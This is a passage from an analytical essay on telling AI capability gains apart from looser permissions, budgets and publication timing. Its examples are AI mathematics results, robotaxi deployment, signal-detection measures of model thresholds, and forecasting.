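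Lean is a programming language in which people, or AI models, write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), a mathematician who uses it on research papers, explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that its main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that has already passed the check. A formal proof takes three steps:

1. The author states the theorem in Lean. "There are infinitely many primes" might become "for every number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$".
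2. The author writes the proof, including details that a paper would skip.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If one step doesn't, it rejects the proof.

Anyone can rerun the check, so readers don't have to trust the company that posted the proof. But the kernel checks the theorem in the code, which may not be the one in the paper's title. The code might also contain an extra axiom or exploit a bug in the kernel. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, therefore recommends a few tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

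In a post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and found that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

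Even so, Lean greatly reduces what a person has to read. One of the October papers, on the Riemann zeta function, runs to 199 pages, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*. A specialist can check those nine lines in minutes and leave the proof to Lean's kernel.

A missing Lean proof is not evidence of an error. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short classical proof that relies on a computer being able to combine a few simple calculations in a reasonable time. This is so obvious that the blog's earlier account of the proof didn't mention it, but formalizing it takes a lot of work.

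### FrontierMath's hardest tier

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hard, mostly private mathematics problems with known answers. It scores the final answer, not a proof. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the July 2025 launch | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised, June 2026 | about 88% |
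| GPT-6 Astra | Revised, June 2026 | 97.6% |

The launch figure comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and the next two come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the latest score to 98%, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the exact figure from OpenAI's tables. The exact figure matches 40 correct answers out of 41. According to systems-analysis.ru, the revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 private ones.

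The revision matters when comparing scores. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across all tiers. Every model's score rose, and the rankings stayed broadly the same. Digital Applied (2026) concluded from this that the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

We can put a rough upper limit on how much of the rise this explains. Suppose that correct answers to all 147 faulty problems, out of 350, were marked wrong, and that Tier 4 had its proportionate share of these problems. A perfect model would then have scored only 58% on the original version. The launch score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on the revised version, so the long comparison would change little. Shorter comparisons could change more. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would become about 65%, which would remove more than half of the 50-point gap between it and Claude Fable 5.

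OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

Once a model misses only one problem in 41 on a benchmark, that benchmark can barely measure improvement in later models. Unsolved problems have no such ceiling, and nobody can leak their answers in advance.

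### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thought that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Fortnow (2026) added in *Open No More* that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

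Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. These failures were not independent, just as the Waymo cars followed one another into the same closure. Other papers in the release build on each other too. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

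The number of problems attempted matters because a model that solves 9% of hard problems would produce about 372 results from 4,000 attempts, and one that solves 0.9% would produce about as many from 40,000. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, which means about 6% of the 4,000 were solved outright.

The number of attempts also affects how fast progress appears to be. OpenAI had published ten results in August, so the October release was 37 times as large. In September, theHigherGeometer passed on a rumor that the August results had taken about 500 attempts. If the rumor is right, the success rate rose from 2% to 9.3%, a factor of 4.7 that may reflect a better model, and the remaining factor of 8 came from OpenAI's decision to try more problems.

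The success rate depends partly on which problems are on the list, so it isn't a pure measure of ability either. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably on a different list.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a hypothesis on which much of theoretical computer science had relied. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Take a long formula such as

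$$(x \lor y \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot x \lor z \lor w) \land \dots$$

and ask whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every bracket true. With $n$ variables, trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. A clever algorithm could make $c$ smaller but could not escape exponential growth.

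Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which takes

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from a much smaller factor. Since $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$, and the hypothesis is false. A stronger version, known as SETH, falls with it. Researchers had used the two to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work.

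OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough for the refutation. Szeider checked in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. The researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by October 28, two days after the announcement.

The result has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated that the algorithm with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the standard methods for solving such puzzles in practice. This doesn't weaken the evidence of mathematical ability, because the hard part was finding an idea that specialists had missed since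 1999.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is unusually specific about human help. It states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, so the reported human help came only after the most important step.

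It leaves out how many runs failed first, and a person presumably chose the problem. Neither point changes the main conclusion, because choosing a famous problem contributes very little to solving it, and failed runs affect the cost of the result more than its difficulty.

Together, these results are the strongest public evidence of a capability gain in any of the seven cases. Nobody could have solved these problems by relaxing a rule or hiring remote staff, and the models could not have memorized answers that did not exist. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven experts in formal proof (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), says that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", though it also warns against rushing to formalize everything. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them, but within five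 years it was finding proofs itself.

### Budgets, problem lists and prompts

The timing and size of the gain are harder to judge, partly because of the money involved. The average October result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Counting failed attempts also raises the cost of the August release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, but if the rumored 500 attempts cost $200 each, the total was $100,000.

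In September, by contrast, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. TechSpot reports that 10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours. Bill Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that he and his co-author, Fortnow, agreed on September 1 that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem for a while. OpenAI announced its solution on September 8. The model may well have been able to solve the problem weeks earlier, in which case the date depended on when the company decided to pay for the attempt.

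Spending can also raise a success rate directly. If one run solves a problem with probability $q$, then $k$ independent runs solve it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 2\%$, five runs give 9.6%, slightly more than the October rate. The whole rise since August could in principle have come from running the same model five times on each problem. Repeated runs work particularly well in mathematics because a checker can pick out the one good proof. But OpenAI describes giving single prompts to single agents, which makes an explanation this simple unlikely.

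Averages also hide exceptions. The October paper on the zeta function, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. Anyone who combined the most impressive result with the average computing time would overestimate what the model can do with little computing.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not skew the results by favoring problems that were easy or suited to AI. The October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the overall success rate. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many candidates. In May, Gasarch thought AI's successes might be rare and confined to lucky cases like counterexamples, but by September conceded that this view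 "did not age well".

Human help is the least documented of these factors. A single prompt can be one sentence stating the problem or several pages suggesting a strategy. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model received for the others. For the August results, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. That matters little for the discovery, but the readable papers make the model seem better at explaining its work alone than it was.

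### When a company chooses to publish

Fortnow's day of progress was the day OpenAI published the results. One of the October manuscripts has September 18 in its file name, and the proof of the unique games conjecture has September 23 in its file name. OpenAI collected at least eighteen days of work and released it all at once, after consulting the advisory group on how to release it. A graph of AI results by publication date would show a spike on October 6, even if the model had produced proofs at a steady rate throughout.

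The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis were delayed too. Anthropic's model found its algorithm on October 16, but the company did not post the paper until October 27, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The eleven days may have gone into writing and formalizing the proof, or OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to stop waiting. Delays of days or weeks hardly affect a comparison between 2025 and 2026, but they matter a good deal for judging which company is ahead or whether progress sped up that autumn.

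## Methods for telling the causes apart

The seven cases leave different things unknown, so no single method would settle them all. The table compares them. A cause that stayed fixed around the time of a change can't explain why the change happened then, though it may still have been necessary for the change.

| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed | Likely binding constraint | Missing datum |
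|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis on freeways | Waymo opened, closed, reopened and again closed the service | California's rule, from March 2024 until the ban of November 2026 | Waymo's estimate of the risk against its own tolerance, then the ban | How many freeway closures the cars met in each period |
| Robotaxis without a monitor | Tesla took monitors out of its Austin cars | Texas law, when the first monitors left | Tesla's own safety standard | How often monitors intervened |
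| Remote helpers | Remote staff took over from people in the cars | The need for some human help | Cost of help, where a system needs it often | Requests per mile, and the share that changed the car's plan |
| Coding agents | Longer runs, fewer approvals | Very little, since models, users and tasks all changed | How much unchecked work users will accept | Old and new agents' success on the same tasks without help |
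| AI prescribing | Utah waived a licensing rule | A physician's approval of every renewal in Doctronic's first phase | State law | Serious errors found by independent reviewers with full records |
| Frontier model releases | Access, filters and refusals, as well as models | Sometimes the weights | The developer's tolerance for misuse and misbehavior | Dated test scores for unreleased models |
| AI mathematics | Models solved famous open problems, and budgets grew | The standard of proof | Capability, then willingness to pay for attempts | The number of failed attempts, and the prompts |

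In five of the seven cases, the company probably already has the missing figure. For the other two, coding agents and AI prescribing, someone would have to run a new test or review.

### Running both versions on the same test

The most direct method is to give the old and new versions the same tasks, with the same human help and the same budget. Using the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version solves 120 of 200 tasks and the new one solves 140. If each version had its own set of 200 tasks, the gain would be about twice its standard error. If both had the same 200, and the new version solved 30 that the old one failed and failed 10 that the old one solved, the gain would be more than three times its standard error.

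The measured gain can depend on how much help both versions get. An old agent might solve 40% of tasks alone and 80% with one hint, while a new agent solves 60% alone and 80% with one hint. The gain is 20 percentage points for a user who wants to leave the agent unattended, and zero for one who will be there to give the hint.

Budgets matter for the same reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found slower progress on benchmarks when it limited how much models could spend on computing during the test. Rising spending strongly influenced progress on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but had significantly less influence on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

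Testers also need to test the whole system, because testing its components separately can miss abilities that come from combining them. Zheng and colleagues rated their data-repair system C4, although each of its component agents reaches only C3, because the system can break a goal into steps and assign them to the right agents.

The method fails if the old version is no longer available, or if the tester doesn't know which version answered. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers in their sample offer dated version names, but only two publish which dated version each general name currently points to. A tester who relies on general names could end up comparing a model with itself. Robotaxi companies can't rerun last year's traffic. They can replay recorded scenes in simulation, but the other drivers in a recording don't react when the new software brakes earlier.

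### Changing only the permission

The opposite experiment keeps the software the same and changes only what people let it do. ExxonMobil's data-repair system would suit this, because people can check its output against known data and undo its repairs. For each job, the company could flip a coin to decide whether the system waits for approval or makes the repair at once. Any systematic difference in results would come from the permission, since the software is the same and the coin flips make the two groups of jobs similar on average.

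The trial would also measure the fraction of errors that the approvers prevent. If 1% of repairs go wrong with approval and 3% without it, that fraction is two thirds. Tesla's crash rates are hard to compare because this fraction, $p$, is unknown for its monitors.

People may spoil the experiment by changing their behavior, for example by giving easier jobs to an agent they know will act alone. The experiment may also be unethical where failures are serious, since a company shouldn't remove monitors from half of an unproven fleet to find out what the monitors contribute. And the result applies only to the version tested, so it can't show how much of last year's progress came from looser permission.

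### Signal detection

When a permission changes, a system usually acts more or less often. Signal detection theory measures this readiness to act separately from the ability to tell good cases from bad ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

Each case is either suitable or unsuitable for the system to act on. The system has some imperfect evidence about which it is, and acts if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let $H$ be the share of suitable cases it acts on and $F$ the share of unsuitable ones. Its sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are

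$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%) \approx 1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for suitable cases and for unsuitable ones, in standard deviations. A system with $d' = 0$ cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a negative value means the system leans towards acting.

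| System | $H$ | $F$ | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Bold | 93% | 31% | 1.48 | −0.50 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

The bold system acts on more cases only because its threshold is half a standard deviation lower, not because it is better at recognizing suitable ones. If 50 of 1,000 cases were unsuitable, the cautious system would act on 806 cases, 8 of them wrongly, and the bold one on about 899, about 16 of them wrongly. Its developer could truthfully announce that the AI now handles 12% more cases. A system that acted on 93% of suitable cases but still only 16% of unsuitable ones would need a $d'$ of about 2.5, which would be a real gain in ability.

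The criterion is linked to risk tolerance but distinct from it. A company that accepts a higher failure rate can let its system act on weaker evidence.

Researchers can easily change a language model's threshold for acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Mistral-Small-24B without changing its weights. On a test of when to use a tool, the share of questions on which the model used it rose from 37% to 55%, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Two other models had nearly equal accuracy on the same test, 65% and 64%, although the first rarely used the tool and the second used it on most questions. They would rank together on a leaderboard, even though the first should use the tool more and the second should use it less.

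*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts. It treated refusing as the action and unsafe requests as the cases that called for it. The average criterion was 0.55 under prompts that favored answering and 0.30 under prompts that favored refusing, and it fell for every model. Sensitivity changed less, and not consistently. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, such a shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The three most advanced models were each tested on only about 30 requests, so the evidence is stronger for the ten open models.

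The separation is imperfect. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that changes meant to shift only language models' response bias also changed $d'$ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The size of the error depends partly on the formula's assumption that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for suitable and unsuitable cases.

That assumption failed in all 42 conditions of *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested three small models on factual questions. The evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones. With a difference in spread typical of those results, a system that scores $d' = 2.0$ when it acts on 16% of unsuitable cases would score only 1.6 when it acts on 50% of them. It would seem to have lost ability, although only its threshold had moved. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testers cannot detect this problem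 from yes-or-no decisions. Testers would need the system's graded confidence in each case.

Cacioli also tried to move the threshold by changing the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. This changed the measured sensitivity too, because a model may give a different answer at a different temperature. So a setting that seems to change only what a system is permitted to do can change its behavior in other ways.

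Sample size is another limit. With 950 suitable cases and 50 unsuitable ones, the 95% interval around a $d'$ of 2 runs from about 1.6 to 2.4. Someone must also determine which cases were suitable, including those where the system did not act.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated skill from threshold without knowing the right answer in every case. They used 5.5 million chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments, where radiologists decided whether patients had pneumonia. Patients with a diagnosis got antibiotics, which often made it impossible to tell whether the diagnosis had been right. But patients with untreated pneumonia tend to come back, so the researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and returned with one within ten days.

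The identifying assumption is that chance largely determined which radiologist saw which patient at a given place and time. If so, each radiologist faced a similar mix of patients, and differences in results came from the radiologists. The assumption is plausible in an emergency department, and patient characteristics that strongly predicted missed diagnoses only weakly predicted which radiologist read the X-ray.

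If radiologists diagnosing pneumonia differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Chan and colleagues found that they missed more, which points to differences in skill. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses 90 of 1,000 patients and misses 5 cases, while a colleague with similar patients diagnoses 120 and misses 15. The colleague finds 10 fewer real cases but makes 30 more diagnoses, and so must make 40 more false ones, however many patients have pneumonia. A difference in threshold alone can't explain why the colleague makes more of both kinds of error.

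When one radiologist instead diagnoses more cases than another and misses fewer, the comparison may not show which is more skilled. The researchers could therefore rank only some pairs from the data alone, so they also fitted a model in which each radiologist receives a noisy signal and chooses a threshold for diagnosis. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages depend on the model as well as on the random assignment.

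The model also suggests that radiologists consider a miss almost seven times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A less skilled radiologist then has good reason to use a lower threshold for diagnosis, so skill and threshold are correlated. We should expect the same of AI systems, because a system that reads scenes badly ought to ask for help more often. When its software improves, a sensible operator will let it act alone more, so capability and permission will increase together.

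A company could copy the design by randomly assigning refill requests to an old and a new version of its software, then following every patient. For robotaxis, the missing outcomes would instead be those of cars that ask for help. An operator can see whether proceeding was safe when a car proceeds, but not what a car that asked for help would have done alone.

### Different rules, and rules that change back

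Comparing places with different rules requires no experiment, but it gives weaker evidence than one because companies do not assign robotaxis to states at random. The software must be the same and the conditions similar in both places, and the difference in rules must not reflect how well the system works in each place. Tesla's services in Texas and California meet these requirements only roughly.

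Comparing how much each place changes over time removes the effect of permanent differences, such as streets that are harder to drive. If weekly rides rise from 100 to 500 in a state that loosens its rule, and from 100 to 200 in one that doesn't, the simple estimate is that the new rule added 300 rides and other causes, such as better software or growing demand, added 100. This assumes that rides would otherwise have grown equally in both states and that the company didn't move cars between them. If it moved cars that provide 50 rides a week to the state with the looser rule, the move added 50 rides there and removed 50 from the other state. The simple estimate is then 100 too high, because the rule added only 200 rides overall.

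Reversals such as Waymo's freeway withdrawals and Aurora's return to using observers help tell the causes apart because software seldom becomes much worse overnight. But a bad update could also explain a reversal, so an outsider needs a dated reason for it and a log of software releases.

The recovery after a restriction is easy to misread, because companies tend to restrict a service after an unusually bad period, and such periods often end on their own. If a fleet averages 4 independent incidents a month, chance alone will produce 8 or more in about one month out of 20. A company that updates its software after such a month can expect incidents to fall by at least half the next month, even if the update does nothing.

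### Counting help and looking for jumps

Counting human help per mile, task or prescription requires a fixed definition of help and a matching count of failures. Time spent helping is often a better unit than the number of calls, because ten one-minute calls take as much work as one ten-minute call. As with robotaxis, the count leaves out unlogged help, and a lower count doesn't show whether a system needs less help or only asks for less.

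Signal detection theory can help with the last problem. Reviewers could estimate the system's hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$ by checking random samples of cases where it asked for help and cases where it went ahead. If the system has only become bolder, both rates will rise and its sensitivity $d'$ will stay about the same. Operators who publish only the number of calls omit most of the data needed for this calculation.

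The remaining method is to look for jumps in performance at software releases or rule changes. It works best when the two happen on different dates, but companies often wait for a new release to widen permissions. It also needs a lot of data. Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles through September. At that rate, it would take about 9 million miles before a release and another 9 million after it to distinguish a one-quarter drop in crashes from chance. At Tesla's best October pace, each 9 million miles would take 17 weeks, and the company would probably put out another release before the second 17 weeks were over.

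A jump at a release doesn't prove a capability gain. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with a lowered threshold. The resulting models acted more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity. A release of one of these models would have new weights but roughly the old ability. They also found that two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, equal in size, fell on opposite sides of the neutral point, one biased against acting and the other biased toward it.

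More computing power can also cause a jump. To tell whether AI itself has sped up AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests checking whether the computing used for training or experiments jumped at the same time as progress. If it did, computing could be the cause. The same check would help explain the jump in OpenAI's mathematics results between August and October.

### When both causes were necessary

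Even perfect data might not yield the number people often want, such as "better software accounts for 60% of this launch". If a launch needed both a better system and a new rule, the lack of either one would have prevented it. Each cause is then responsible for 100% of the launch, so the shares add up to 200%.

Chan and colleagues studied many radiologists, so they could estimate what percentage of the variation in the radiologists' decisions would disappear if all were equally skilled. The same calculation can't be done for a single launch, because there is no such variation to divide between causes.

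One way to force an answer is to calculate the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation. It adds the causes one at a time, credits each with the change it makes, and averages over all possible orders. Here, nothing changes until both the better system and the new rule are in place, so whichever comes second gets all the credit. Each therefore averages 50%, regardless of how much work it took.

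The split is more informative when each cause would change the launch date on its own. In the launch-date model, suppose a system starts at 8 failures per million miles, its failure rate halves every two years, and the operator tolerates 1 failure per million miles. The system launches in year 6. If the failure rate halves every year instead, it launches in year 3. If only the tolerance rises, to 4 failures per million miles, it launches in year 2. With both changes it launches in year 1, five years earlier than with neither.

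| Order | Credit to faster improvement | Credit to higher tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Faster improvement first | 3 years | 2 years |
| Higher tolerance first | 1 year | 4 years |
| Average (Shapley) | 2 years | 3 years |

The Shapley split gives software 40% of the credit, which is the average of its share when counted first (60%) and when counted second (20%). Weighting the two orders equally is a convention, and so is measuring the change in the wait in years. If the change is measured as a ratio, the order doesn't matter, because faster software improvement always halves the wait and higher tolerance always cuts it to a third. No change of scale removes the dependence on order when both causes were strictly necessary, because neither has any effect alone.

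Each cause's share of the credit also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. If a launch needed better software, a new rule and affordable backup, each gets a third of the credit. If the analyst splits backup into cheaper staff and faster connections, both necessary, the software's share falls to a quarter.

The division of credit also depends on the starting date. California's March 2024 permit is a necessary cause of Waymo's freeway service and gets a share of the credit if the account starts in 2023, but it gets none if the account starts in the summer of 2024, when the permit was already in place.

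Stating what would have happened without each cause is usually clearer. In the worked example, the launch would have come one year later without the faster improvement and two years later without the higher tolerance. These delays don't add up to the full five years, and they don't need to, because each is the effect of removing one cause on its own.

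## What this means for forecasts

Dividing the credit for a past launch among better software, looser rules and cheaper backup is partly a matter of convention. A forecaster still has to divide it, because these three trends will not continue at the same pace as each other.

One error is to mistake a rule change for technical acceleration. If Utah approved all of its roughly 40 new proposals for healthcare AI pilots in one year, approvals the next year would fall back to the number of new proposals that arrived, but someone who extended the curve would expect hundreds.

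The opposite error is to mistake a legal or commercial delay for a technical failure. Waymo served five US cities at the start of 2026, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), and was open to the public in 14 by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). A forecaster who judged the software by the earlier years of slow expansion would have predicted too few cities. Judging it by the later jump would imply, implausibly, that the software became nearly three times better in eight months.

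### Self-driving cars as evidence about general AI

Both errors are possible in a long dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. In 2019 Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that a machine with human-level abilities should be able to drive, so AGI cannot come before self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to phase in over 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off.

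Yarrow Bouchard made a probabilistic version of the argument in 2023. Bouchard thought driving was a much narrower problem than general intelligence, so Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, should arrive well before AGI. If AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, the absence of such cars in 2023 would be surprising. Bouchard noted that the argument could fail if, for example, driving is nearly as hard as general intelligence, or a car's onboard computer is too small for the large models behind recent progress.

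Regulation was not the only barrier to a wider rollout of robotaxis. Some people argued that the remaining barriers were political and regulatory, because riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and several Chinese cities could already hail a robotaxi. Others replied that the technology was unfinished too, because Cruise's cars contacted remote staff every few miles. The second view was closer to the truth, although Cruise's help sessions covered only 2–4% of driving time. Waymo later had permission to sell freeway rides in California for twenty months before using it.

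How much the absence of Level 5 cars should change a forecast depends on how likely they were to be absent for other reasons. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. If Level 5 cars would be missing in 2023 with probability 50% in a world where AGI is coming and 90% in a world where it isn't, their absence lowers the chance of AGI to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 36\%.$$

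If there was also an even chance that law or cost would have kept the cars off the road however good the software was, the two probabilities rise to 75% and 95%. The chance of AGI then falls only to 44%, so the update is less than half as large as before.

AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, while robotaxis still operate only in limited areas and conditions. Brooks's point is still true by definition, since an AI that can't drive is not fully general. But the lack of Level 5 cars was a poor guide to when AI would do original research.

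### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Most people he talked to thought this was too optimistic, and he went on to make about a dozen similar bets. He lost them. The first service that might have counted opened in Phoenix in 2022.

In 2016 Christiano gave a 60% chance of reaching ten cities, and in 2023 he thought 30–40% would have been more reasonable on the same evidence. But 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%, because by 2023 the technology and regulation were mature enough that the exact date depended on many chance events, including the pandemic. Christiano's main technical lesson was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside.

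Christiano warned against assuming that every use of AI will face the same gap. A driver makes a long series of quick judgments and can't undo them, while a programmer can test code before anyone relies on it. The rapid spread of coding agents since then supports this distinction.

In 2023, Christiano gave a new median forecast of about two and a half years, or around January 2026, for deployment in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo reached its tenth city between January and early September 2026. If ten of its cities are among the 50 largest, as seems likely, this forecast was off by at most eight months. The 2016 forecast was off by about three years. Both forecasts were about deployment, so we can't infer much from either result about when the software became good enough.

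### Karpathy's nines and Brooks's hidden humans

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years. At roughly two years per nine, the failure rate halves about every seven months, and requiring a failure rate ten times lower delays a launch by about two years. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the public will accept robotaxis that are as safe as human drivers or will insist on far safer ones.

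Karpathy also suspected that companies had replaced the driver with people passengers can't see. He was partly right. Tesla's crash reports show that remote staff sometimes drive the cars. But Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, too few for each car to have a hidden driver.

Karpathy argued that Waymo had few cars because they were uneconomical. Hubbard (2026) reports figures consistent with this in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, but nearly half of the miles it now drives are without a passenger. Karpathy also expected Tesla's approach to scale better, which is still unconfirmed. Tesla's driverless cars covered about a seventh as many miles in their best October week as Waymo's fleet covered each week early in the year.

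Brooks gives even more weight to hidden human help. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not exist in a major US city before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service looks and feels like one, but does not count it because people help the cars. He treats the rate of human intervention as the key metric for the next decade because it will determine profitability.

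A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 illustrated his concern. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that answers came late, and the stopped cars added to the congestion. Waymo then planned an update that would let cars proceed more decisively in an outage. A later fall in requests would partly reflect Waymo's decision to have its cars request confirmation less often.

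Brooks was less accurate about which companies would matter. He named only Waymo and Zoox, and wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Three weeks later Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its cars, and by October its driverless cars were covering more than half a million miles a week.

In a later essay, *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, Bouchard cited the size of Waymo's fleet, then about 2,000 cars. Waymo had made deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles, so a shortage of cars was not holding it back. But we would expect a small fleet if the software weren't ready or if the service lost money on each ride. The fleet has since more than doubled.

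The 2018 deals are also a warning to optimists. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls believing around that time that large-scale commercialization was near, and compares the AI industry's mood in early 2025 to the mood then.

### Tenfold or threefold

The longest runs in Claude Code grew about 1.8-fold in roughly three months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year ($1.8^4 \approx 10.5$).

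Suppose instead that half of the growth came from a one-off rise in users' trust. Growth multiplies, so half of it means the square root, and the quarter's 1.8 splits into a factor of 1.34 from trust and another 1.34 from everything else. If only the second factor continues, yearly growth is $1.34^4 \approx 3.2$. More generally, if a share $s$ of the logarithmic growth was a one-off, the yearly factor is

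$$1.8^{4(1-s)}.$$

| One-off share of the growth | Growth over the next year | A 45-minute run becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5-fold | 7.9 hours |
| A quarter | 5.8-fold | 4.4 hours |
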